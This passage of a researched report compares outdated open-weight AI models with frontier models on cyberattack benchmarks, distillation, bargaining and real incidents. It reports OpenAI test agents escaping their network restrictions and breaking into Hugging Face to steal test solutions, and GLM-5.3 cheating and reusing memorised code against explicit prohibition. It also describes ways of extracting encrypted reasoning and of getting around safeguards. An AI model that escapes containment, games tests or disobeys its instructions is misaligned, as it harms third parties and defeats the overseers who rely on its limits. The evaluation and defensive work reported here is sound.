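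This explanation fits the results, but so do others. Chinese models have trailed American ones in cyber tests since early 2025, and Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 less on such tasks. The case for distillation would be stronger if the model were also weak in other fields where Anthropic blocks answers. If the explanation is right, a leader can keep a particular skill from spreading while still selling access to everything else.

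### The defences of autumn 2026

Distillers especially want a model's reasoning, because it contains steps that the final answer leaves out. OpenAI encrypts this reasoning but sends the encrypted block to the customer's software, which returns it with each new request. In the summer of 2026, independent researchers got around the encryption by giving a frontier model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, which wrote it out in plain text. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, the method worked against OpenAI, Anthropic and Google until the companies blocked it.

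On 12 October Anthropic announced that distillers were extracting 90 to 99 per cent less reasoning than before. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes three defences. Older Claude models can no longer read the reasoning of newer ones, two classifiers screen for attempts to extract it, and Anthropic links suspicious accounts so that it can ban whole networks, sometimes within two hours. The figures come from Anthropic and cover only its own platform, so distillers may have moved elsewhere.

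OpenAI followed in November. *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that, in the company's internal tests, automated attacks recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra.

But hiding the reasoning may not be enough to stop distillation. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained two versions of a student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive security. One version saw the teacher's exact reasoning, while the other saw only the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that a customer sees. The version with the exact reasoning usually did better at first. After further training, it stayed ahead only with the most computation that OpenAI tested, and the other version did better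 with less. OpenAI still thinks that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of cyber skills, but the version that never saw the reasoning did well enough to suggest that a leader would have to withhold its answers too.

The defences seem to have slowed Chinese developers. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* blame the defences for part of the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 and for slower work at Moonshot. One source adds that Moonshot has begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. The companies were also short of chips, so it is hard to tell how much each cause contributed.

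### If the leader stops serving outsiders

A consolidator that closes its service to outsiders cuts off the supply of new answers. Holders can keep training on the answers they have saved, but those reflect only what the leader's models could do by the last day of access. At best, this training would bring an open model level with the frontier of that day, after which it would fall behind as fast as any other frozen model. If the lag and the doubling time are both four months, the model would have 1/8 of the frontier's horizon a year after access ended, instead of 1/16.

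Other developers' models could replace the leader's as teachers, as Google's and Meta's reportedly have for Moonshot. Distillation is therefore fully blocked only when every developer with a stronger model refuses access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already share information about suspected distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. An open model can also be a teacher. The American company Thinking Machines reportedly used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. But a teacher has to be better than its student, so the best open model has no open teacher, except perhaps models with different strengths.

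A leader that still needs customers can't easily close its service. Anthropic says that blocking distillers meant refusing payment for trillions of tokens. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that developers have also bought conversation logs from legitimate accounts, a practice that is harder to stop. A leader can instead restrict certain uses. Anthropic added safeguards to Fable 5 related to the development of frontier language models, a step that Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* criticises.

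### Limits

The base model limits how far later work can improve it, but nobody has measured that limit well. More attempts at a problem can turn up right answers that the model produces only occasionally. In one AlphaCode test, a small model with a million attempts per problem beat a model trained with about a hundred times as much computation but given only a thousand attempts. More attempts don't help if the model never produces a right answer or nobody can recognise one. Holders of the weights can also have a model write its own exercises, check its solutions automatically and train it on the correct ones. This doesn't require a stronger model as a teacher, but it suits programming far better than work whose results take months to judge.

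Outdated knowledge is easier to fix. A holder can connect the model to a search engine or a store of recent documents, and Davidson and colleagues estimate that teaching a model to use a web browser cost about 0.01 per cent as much as its original training. The model still has to understand what it finds, and it may struggle with software that the leader's newer systems have written in unfamiliar ways.

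Improvement also takes skilled people. In one CyberGym search for unknown flaws, the models caused 759 crashes across 60 software projects, and manual checking confirmed nine new vulnerabilities, or about one for every 84 crashes. Training a judge model for mathematical reasoning required almost no computation, but people had to mark 800,000 reasoning steps, which would take more than 1,100 hours even at five seconds a step.

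Limited computing power restricts further training of a released model much less than it restricts building a replacement. By October 2026, the largest Chinese training run had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If further training takes 1 per cent of that, a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 processors, sustaining 3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about two years, and 750 processors would need about eight days. Repeating the original training run on the same 750 processors would take more than two years. The American rule of November 2026 requires licences for Chinese use of overseas computing above roughly the capacity of those 750 processors. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects limits on computing power to affect pretraining most, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). A medium-sized group could therefore keep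 adapting an old base model for years without being able to build a new one.

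## Controlled tests: what weaker models can do against the same targets and against stronger models

Most tests that compare open and closed models on the same targets concern cyberattacks, which matter for deterrence and, less directly, for defence. In 2026 the best open models scored about as well as closed models had four to seven months earlier. But average scores can hide a much larger difference in complete attacks, where one model succeeds half the time and another never does. On some targets, though, a weaker model was good enough.

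### The same tasks, a few months apart

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models on 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as cryptography or finding flaws in a program. The easiest 18 suit a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest eight usually require more than ten years of it. Each model had five attempts per task.

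GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In the institute's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

AISI also ran the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a frontier model in cyber skills. The lag looks longer for extended attacks than for single skills, but AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than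 narrow tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan.

The open models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' list prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. $85 would cover about 71 runs of DeepSeek's model, but repeating runs helps only if they fail for different reasons.

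AISI did not tune its set-up for the open models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also cautions that open models may not match the next closed models just because they matched those of February. Two closed models from April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that the institute had seen.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached a similar estimate. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's cyber abilities resemble those of Opus 4.6, four months older, and its overall abilities resemble those of GPT-5.2, six months older. The size of the gap to the strongest closed model depended heavily on the test:

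| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| Security puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3% | 65.6% |
| Exploit development (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 57.2% |

GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview both score close to full marks on the mathematics and science tests, so the stronger Mythos Preview offers almost nothing extra to someone who only needs answers to questions like these. Some of this equality may come from preparation, though, because the tests are public. On PortBench, which is private, GLM-5.2 scored about half as much as Mythos Preview.

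CAISI downloaded a version of the weights that Z.ai had compressed to half the original size and ran it on rented servers. It reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks, so a well-equipped user can get the advertised performance from the weights without Z.ai's help.

The six-to-seven-month cyber lag that Epoch AI reported in October is for a newer model, GLM-5.3, which scored highest among open models on a version of the ECI limited to cyber tests. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so that lag puts it level with the closed frontier of early 2026, before the jump in April. Epoch's longer figure may mean that open models had not fully matched that jump, or only that Epoch used different tests.

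### What an average score can hide

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the British and American institutes tested it together. On ExploitBench, a model receives a vulnerable version of the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, along with the fix for the flaw. It then builds the most powerful exploit it can, meaning a working attack that uses the flaw. The benchmark covers 41 flaws and gives credit for up to 16 milestones on each, from crashing the program to taking full control of it.

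The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 per cent and the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 three points lower two weeks earlier, so differences of a few points mean little. Kimi K3's score was somewhat less than half the leaders' average. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also counts complete exploits, meaning those that took full control. The leading models built 20 out of 41 on average, and Kimi K3 built none.

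Because the benchmark gives partial credit, two models can have almost the same average score even if only one can complete an exploit, which is what an attacker needs. A model that reaches 5 of the 16 milestones on every flaw scores 31 per cent and completes no exploits. A model that reaches all 16 on 13 flaws and none on the other 28 scores 32 per cent and completes 13. Anyone using benchmark scores to judge whether an old model can deter a consolidator would therefore need to know how many exploits it completes as well as its average score.

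Kimi K3 had no successes in 41 tasks, but the test can't show whether its true success rate is zero or just low. If the true rate were 7 per cent, it would still score zero about one time in twenty, and a determined attacker making hundreds of attempts might get several complete exploits. If the true rate were zero, extra attempts would achieve nothing.

On the simulated network, Kimi K3 completed the whole 32-step attack in one of its ten runs, although it reached only step 17 on average. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and GLM-5.2 averaged 11. Four closed models already available to the public had completed the attack before, and the best two did so in six and seven runs out of ten.

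Small differences in reliability per step become large differences in success over a long attack. If a model has to pass 32 steps in a row, with the same chance of passing each one, it completes the attack one time in ten at 93 per cent per step and about two times in three at 98.7 per cent. This calculation also predicts averages of 12 and 26 steps completed, somewhat below the real ones, probably because some steps are much harder than others. An old model can be almost as reliable as the leader's on each step and still fail at nearly every long attack.

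If the runs were independent, a model that succeeds one time in ten would need 22 runs for a 90 per cent chance of at least one success, while one that succeeds seven times in ten would need two. Where attempts are easy to repeat and nobody is monitoring them, this isn't much of a disadvantage. But Kimi K3's one success in ten runs is weak evidence of its true success rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

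UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone has given it a way in. They tested the American models with their developers' outer safeguards switched off, though ordinary customers get them with the safeguards on. This is the right comparison for a contest with a consolidator, because the leader can use its own model without restrictions.

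### From no complete exploits to one in eight

GLM-5.3 soon built complete exploits, which Kimi K3 had not done. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts when Anthropic ran it on ExploitBench. Mythos Preview, announced four months before GLM-5.3's release, did so in 56. These rates of 12 and 14 per cent are not directly comparable with the 20 out of 41 in the joint test, which used different models and a different set-up. On a private Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 fully succeeded at 4 per cent of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had succeeded at none.

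Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in portraying open weights as dangerous, but Z.ai's own figures also show a large improvement. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's score for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench as 54.4 per cent. That is more than twice what the institutes measured for GLM-5.2 and close to CAISI's score for Mythos Preview.

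By then Anthropic, the leader, had a newer model, Mythos 5, which scored 78 per cent on the same benchmark. In a separate six-hour test of attack development, Mythos 5 completed 247 tasks and GLM-5.3 completed 130. The two were nearly level at finding flaws, with GLM-5.3 scoring 84.5 per cent on CyberGym and Mythos 5 scoring 83.8. Holders of GLM-5.3 may therefore be better able to find and repair flaws in their own systems than its attack results suggest.

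These results are consistent with a capability threshold. The average score roughly doubled between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, but the rate of completed exploits went from undetectable to about one in eight attempts. Z.ai attributes the new cyber skills to post-training, so an outdated model just short of such a threshold might cross it later if its holders can train it as well as its developer could.

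The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 longer scenarios based on real incidents, in which the model had to choose a route, coordinate dependent steps and recover from failures. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model completed three scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Irregular had seen the same pattern of progress in closed models starting with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. That suggests open models lag by about eight months on these scenarios, which is longer than on narrow tasks and consistent with what AISI found on its simulated network.

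Irregular also hid flaws in open-source code and had GLM-5.3 look for them. The model used code memorised from training in roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined. This code sometimes provided an early clue and sometimes only confirmed what the model had already found. In other tests, the model repeatedly reproduced memorised code even though Irregular had explicitly prohibited it.

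Reliance on remembered code is a particular problem for an outdated model, because its memory stops at the date of its training data. It may keep finding flaws in old software it knows but do worse on newer programs. Much of the world's infrastructure runs on old software, so the model's usefulness could decline slowly. But a leader that rewrote its own systems would take away this advantage. Help Net Security notes that closed models rely on memory too, so remembered code probably inflates the scores of both open and closed models.

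### When a weaker model is enough

Software companies often publish the code that fixes a flaw before the update reaches users. Anyone who reads that code can work out what the flaw was and attack people who don't have the update yet. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because the fix shows where to look.

Anthropic measured how well models of different strength turn security patches into working exploits. Mythos Preview, working on its own, built eight exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches and eight from 21 patches to the Windows kernel, whose source code is not public. Anthropic's weaker public models, with their safeguards off, also built some exploits, but fewer.

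Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on the same kind of problem in October 2026. The researchers told the model which browser version to attack and gave it the public code changes made since that version came out. It produced a working attack on each of the six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October, and every attack could read files on a visitor's computer, according to iXBT's *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). Each attack took 12 to 48 hours and, by Epoch AI's estimate, cost about $1,000.

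The model did this six times out of six, while the stronger Mythos Preview had succeeded with only eight of 18 repairs in Anthropic's test. But Anthropic counted how many individual repairs yielded an exploit, whereas an attacker in Epoch's test could choose among all the repairs waiting to reach users. If 20 repairs are waiting and a weak model has an independent 10 per cent chance with each, it has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding with at least one. Both models would get in, though the stronger one would do so sooner and in more ways.

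All six attacks succeeded, but each relied on an unpublished flaw in Firefox as well as on published repairs. The model found and exploited the same unpublished flaw every time, so the result is less impressive than six independent successes would be. Epoch reported the flaw to Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, which fixed it in the release of 27 October.

iXBT reports that Epoch spent about $100,000 trying to achieve the same result against Chrome and failed, though a better model might succeed. The same model, at about the same time, succeeded against the other browser for a hundredth of the cost, which shows how much depends on the target.

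If the leader uses a far better model to find flaws in shared software and then publishes the patches, anyone can study the patches to learn where the flaws were. Understanding a patch is easier than finding the flaw, so an old model gets some benefit from the leader's progress. A consolidator could protect its own systems by installing patches before publishing them, or by never publishing them. Users who update slowly would be most exposed, and they are at least as likely to be hospitals and small firms as the consolidator.

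In 2026, after Anthropic had publicised several flaws that Mythos Preview found in widely used software, the security company AISLE gave the relevant code to small, cheap open models. They recovered much of the same analysis. AISLE concludes that the system around a model matters more than the model itself, which the experiments with harnesses also suggest.

But AISLE had already picked out the relevant code. Mythos Preview had to find those passages in very large programs, which is much harder than recognising a flaw in a short extract. False alarms also become a serious problem in a full search. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (small, self-contained pieces of code), one of which contains a serious flaw. A model that wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound ones will produce about 500 false alarms and at most one real finding, all of which must be checked.

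AISLE could answer that a harness can divide a program into pieces and test each finding automatically, which is plausible for some kinds of flaw. Its experiment shows that small models can do one important part of the work, but not that they could have made the same discoveries. A holder who learns where to look in some other way, such as from a published fix, may need little more than that part.

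### Bargaining between unequal agents

When AI agents bargain, they compete directly, and a better price for one is a worse price for the other, unlike in cyber tests, where each model faces the same target separately. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had agents negotiate over consumer products. They gave the buyer's agent a budget and told the seller's agent what the product had cost. Some models consistently got better deals than others. Agents also made mistakes, such as spending more than the budget or accepting unreasonable offers.

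Anthropic ran a similar test with real goods in Project Deal, described in 2026. Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings for them. In some rounds, some employees had the stronger Opus 4.5 and the rest had the smaller Haiku 4.5. Opus got better prices, by roughly two or three dollars an item, and people with Haiku generally didn't notice their disadvantage. The experiment was small and limited to one company. The two models were also about the same age, so it measured the effect of a difference in strength but did not directly test a model that is years old.

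A few per cent on each deal can still add up to a large loss. If a shop's profit is 5 per cent of sales and its agent gives away 3 per cent of sales, the shop loses three fifths of its profit. Competitors with better agents could use the difference to cut prices. People who worry about the strategy-stealing assumption have this kind of gradual loss of resources in mind, and it would not require an attack.

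A seller's costs and a buyer's budget limit how much a weaker agent can lose in a single deal. If a shirt costs the shop $20 and the customer will pay at most $30, the shop's agent can give up no more than $10 however badly it negotiates, provided it never sells below cost. Keeping to such a limit depends on absolute rather than relative capability, and an ordinary program can enforce it by rejecting any deal outside the range. The holder could also post fixed prices instead of bargaining. This protection works less well for complicated contracts, where a stronger agent might hide the cost in terms that the weaker one doesn't understand.

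If the consolidator is the only supplier of something essential, the old agent's weakness hardly matters, because even a brilliant negotiator gets poor terms when it can't refuse the deal.

### Active defenders, hardened systems and gaps of years

The simulated networks have no human or automated defenders, setting off alarms carries no penalty, and the designers built in a route to the goal. If a real defender had a 2 per cent chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps, only about half of otherwise successful attacks would get through. At 5 per cent, fewer than one in five would. A weaker model would probably be stopped more often, because it makes more failed attempts at each step and each one gives the defender another chance to notice.

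The tests also don't use an old model as the defender, so a high score for finding flaws doesn't show how many a stronger attacker would find in the same system afterwards.

ExploitBench uses flaws that have already been fixed, so it can't show whether an old model could break into a system that the leader had thoroughly checked. Firefox comes closer to such a test. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, after gaining access to Mythos Preview, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* claims that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

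Five months later, GLM-5.3 could still break into Firefox. A large clean-up with a frontier model had therefore not made the browser safe from an open one, at least while new fixes were published before users received them. But GLM-5.3 was only months old and roughly as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits. A consolidator would have more time to prepare, better models, and the option of keeping its code private. Chrome may be a better guide to what an old model would face against a consolidator's systems.

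All the comparisons between open and closed models cover gaps of less than a year, but older test results give some idea of longer gaps. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models completed just over 10 per cent of AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and half by late 2025. The length of the cyber tasks they could finish alone grew from less than ten minutes of expert work in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025. A model frozen in 2023 would be useless against the 20-hour simulated network, however many times anyone ran it.

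A model frozen in 2026 won't necessarily be as useless in 2029 as the models of 2023 are now. The 2023 models could not complete such an attack, whereas Kimi K3 has done it once and GLM-5.3 can build working exploits. How useful these newer models remain depends less on how good the frontier becomes than on how many systems stay as weak as the ones in these tests. Researchers could measure that directly by running the same copy of GLM-5.3 against each new version of Firefox for several years. If its success rate fell quickly, even with better harnesses, old models would lose most of their value as a threat to anyone who keeps their software up to date.

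## Cases of real use: independence, defence and misuse

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs the largest public repository of open models, used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate a break-in by AI agents running on stronger models. This is the closest real case so far to outsiders using a weaker model of their own to defend themselves against a frontier model. But the open model had come out only a month earlier, so the case does not show whether an outdated model would have worked.

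### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents came from a test OpenAI was running on its own systems. In the test, ExploitGym, agents try to find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off its usual misuse filters and made its models less likely to refuse, as Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

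OpenAI had restricted the agents' internet access, but they escaped through an unknown flaw in Artifactory, the program that supplied their software packages. They then set up a base on a machine that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left unsecured, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. From there they exploited Hugging Face's system for processing uploaded datasets, collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July.

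Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's later technical account. The company believes the agents guessed that it hosted the solutions to their test and wanted to steal them. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed connected with that test or a similar one. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions the company recovered had failed.

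Hugging Face's own AI-based monitoring linked the warning signs but did not alert the staff on call, Tech Trenches reports. After learning of the intrusion, the team had to work out what thousands of automated actions had done. It first sent the records, which contained real attack commands and code, to frontier models through their developers' paid services. The services blocked the requests because their safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face later named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they had "refused a large part of that work", Forlini reports.

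The team switched to Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines. It used the model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the agents had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours, when it would usually take days. The company also used open models, chiefly GLM-5.2, to decipher most of the commands the agents had encrypted. No stolen credentials or attack data left its systems.

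### What the open model contributed

GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face's team understand the damage after the agents had already taken credentials and opened the datasets. The company's engineers closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. Some coverage gave the model too much credit. For example, *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) presents it as having rescued the company.

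For that job, a weaker model that the team controlled was more useful than a stronger one that refused requests. Suppose the stronger model correctly interprets 95 per cent of the records it processes, and the weaker one correctly interprets 80 per cent of all records. The weaker model correctly interprets more records once the stronger one refuses more than about 16 per cent of them. If the stronger model refuses 60 per cent, it correctly interprets only 38 per cent of the total. Exame's *Como um modelo de IA chinês salvou a Hugging Face* (2026) likewise attributes the Chinese model's advantage to control, not performance.

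Reading records also suits an old model better than stopping an attack in progress. The events have already happened, so the attacker can't respond to the analysis. The work splits into small pieces, so more copies of the model can handle a longer log. The agents took 17,600 actions in about four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds, which would be too much for a person to review but manageable for a few servers.

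But a hostile attacker could make the records much harder to read. According to the security training organisation SANS, the Hugging Face records were full of the agents' monologues and of benchmark code that looked like malicious software. The agents probably produced most of this clutter by accident. An attacker could deliberately plant false evidence designed to fool a particular open model, since anyone can download that model and practise on it. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from logs that the agents had left on their base machine, which a more careful attacker would have erased.

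OpenAI was not trying to dominate Hugging Face, and it cooperated afterwards. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible when it asked for its credentials to be revoked and found that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI then contributed to Hugging Face's report and shut down the prototype. A consolidator would be more likely to deny the attack and try again with what it had learned.

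Providers could also change the policy that led to the refusals. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, argued after the incident that American companies should not restrict their models on tasks that Chinese models will do. If Anthropic had a reliable way to recognise investigators, Hugging Face might have finished the work with Fable. A consolidator, however, could deliberately refuse to serve its opponents, and appealing would not help them.

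Hugging Face recommends that organisations choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident, though it does not present its experience as an argument against safeguards on hosted models. SANS agrees that a process for requesting exceptions can't replace a model they run themselves. A few others have reported similar trouble with closed models, and The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* mentions one such experience. A developer claimed that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs for $250 after American models refused, but SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that this is one user's account and not a benchmark result.

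Many organisations could not do what Hugging Face did. The official instructions for GLM-5.2 describe a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 processors, according to Hyperstack, which rents out computing hardware. In the comments under the disclosure, one reader asked whether a 27-billion-weight Qwen model would be enough for a smaller company. Another answered that GLM-5.2 would run on four of Nvidia's small Spark computers, but neither reader had tested it on an attack of this size. Hugging Face could test how much a model's size and age matter by giving the same records to smaller and older open models.

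### When hosted access disappears

The US government had shown a month earlier how quickly customers can lose a hosted model. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disabled both models for every customer the same day to be sure of complying. It understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, but objected that the method had revealed only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find.

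Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, nineteen days later, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need to check the nationality of their AI users.

Anyone running GLM-5.2 on their own hardware could have kept using it through a similar order against Z.ai. But most of Anthropic's customers didn't need an open model that June, because the order left Anthropic's other models available. Tom's Hardware reports that GLM-5.2 scored 90 points less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on a test of long office projects. If the points work like chess ratings, GLM-5.2 would win about 37 per cent of direct comparisons. The best replacement for Fable was therefore probably another closed model.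 Open copies would matter much more if a government withdrew every strong hosted model at once.

A leader can also withdraw access for commercial reasons. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI announced on 28 August that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor, which makes software for programmers. Cursor's new owner, SpaceX, develops competing AI models. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the cutoff, giving Cursor eleven weeks to prepare, whereas Anthropic's customers had lost access to Fable within hours.

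An open model could keep a product like Cursor's working after such a cut-off, but the product might still lose customers, because programmers can move to a rival tool that offers the newest OpenAI model. Switching to an open model is therefore easier for someone who uses AI in their own work than for a company that resells it.

### Prices and usage

There is some evidence that open models limit what closed developers can charge. Björkegren cites two studies, by Demirer and colleagues and by Nagle and Yue, which found that open models cost 70 to 90 per cent less than closed models of equivalent ability. Demirer and colleagues also found that the shares of open and closed models in one online marketplace moved with their relative price and capability. This suggests that the two compete for the same buyers, and that a frozen model would lose customers as closed models improved.

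Even so, a frozen model might limit price increases for a long time. Suppose a closed developer charges $10 for a task that an equally able open model does for $2. If the developer halves its price every year, it becomes the cheaper choice after about two years and four months. The open model then no longer pushes prices down, but customers can go back to it if the developer later tries to charge more than $2. This only works for tasks that the open model can do, and only if customers can still get hardware to run it.

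The bond market offers more indirect evidence. Andrews and Farboodi had found that interest rates on long-term US government bonds fell around the releases of a set of mostly closed models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) compared 23 open and 24 closed models released between late 2022 and 2025. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 after, rates fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around the typical open one.

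The difference might mean that investors expect open models to spread the gains from AI more widely, or that they expect companies to borrow more because using open models can require private computing clusters. The release dates may instead have coincided with other news. In some of Björkegren's checks, the rise around open releases was hard to distinguish from the existing trend, so the contrast between open and closed models is more reliable than the rise itself.

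Björkegren found no meaningful difference in the market's response according to how far a model trailed the frontier. But all the models in the study were new when the market responded, so the finding may not apply to old models. Investors may have reacted to the prospect of more open releases, which a frozen model doesn't offer.

### How long "good enough" lasts

People who defend using weaker models often argue that a model only has to be good enough for the work. Some of the clearest evidence for this comes from hackers. The Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 found that Chinese hackers preferred DeepSeek's models, although Kimi K3 was more powerful. DeepSeek was cheap and capable enough, and it had few safeguards against misuse, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. TeamT5 had seen no incident involving Kimi K3 by August and thought hackers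 found it too expensive to run.

For a business, though, whether a model is good enough depends partly on its competitors. Suppose two accounting firms each spend 80 on staff and 20 on everything else for each job, and each firm's model takes over a fifth of the staff work at negligible cost, so that a job costs 84. One firm keeps its old model, while the other upgrades and has AI take over another tenth of the original staff work each year, which lowers its cost per job by 8 a year. If the upgrading firm needs a profit of 15 per cent of its price, it can charge 84 once its cost has fallen to about 71, which takes roughly nineteen months. The firm with the old model then has to sell at cost or lose customers.

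The result depends heavily on how much a better model improves the work. If upgrading saves the second firm only 2 a year, the first firm has more than six years. A firm might also keep its clients for longer if they value confidentiality, or if it works in a market closed to the leader's customers.

A hospital with no competitors might use the same copy of an open-weight model for its paperwork for ten years, but that copy could become inadequate for security much sooner if attackers upgrade their tools.

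### Attacks with DeepSeek's model

The best-documented misuse came in October 2026. CrowdStrike reported that a hacking group with links to China, which it calls Vapor Panda, had attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in eleven days. The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms providers and American defence and semiconductor companies. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the group used ARTEX, a harness that splits an intrusion among several agents, and ran it mostly on a DeepSeek model. A person chose the targets and gave the agents instructions at important points.

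It is uncertain how many of the attacks succeeded. CrowdStrike's report confirmed that the hackers had been active inside nine organisations. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the company separately told the news site CyberScoop that the hackers had compromised about 140. However, that figure includes cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence.

AI mainly increased the speed and number of the attacks. The agents could issue more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with up to 40 for a person typing, and they switched to another approach when one failed. The techniques were familiar, and an old model can do a lot of damage where the victims' security is outdated. In one case, the operator gave the agents a 2022 file from a Greek government body, and the authentication keys in it still worked.

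In a single intrusion, the planning agents processed about 1.4 billion tokens of input. That would cost $1,400 at $1 per million tokens, or $14,000 at $10. If all 200 attacks had used as many tokens, the totals would be $280,000 and $2.8 million. Costs on this scale help explain why hackers might choose a cheap model over a better one.

But it isn't clear whether Vapor Panda ran DeepSeek's model on its own machines or paid for a hosted service, which makes the campaign weaker evidence about open weights. If it used a service, the provider could have closed its accounts. The group also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify, and ARTEX can connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. NDTV reports that other hackers have used ChatGPT and Claude Code in their operations, although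 TeamT5 says getting around Western models' safeguards takes much more effort.

Anyone who keeps an old open model can also keep the tools that make it dangerous, even after their developer withdraws them. ARTEX's developer withdrew the harness's code in October because hackers were misusing it, but copies are still circulating, including a commercial edition. iTnews reports that Google's researchers had seen several groups use ARTEX since late August, including criminals seeking ransom payments.

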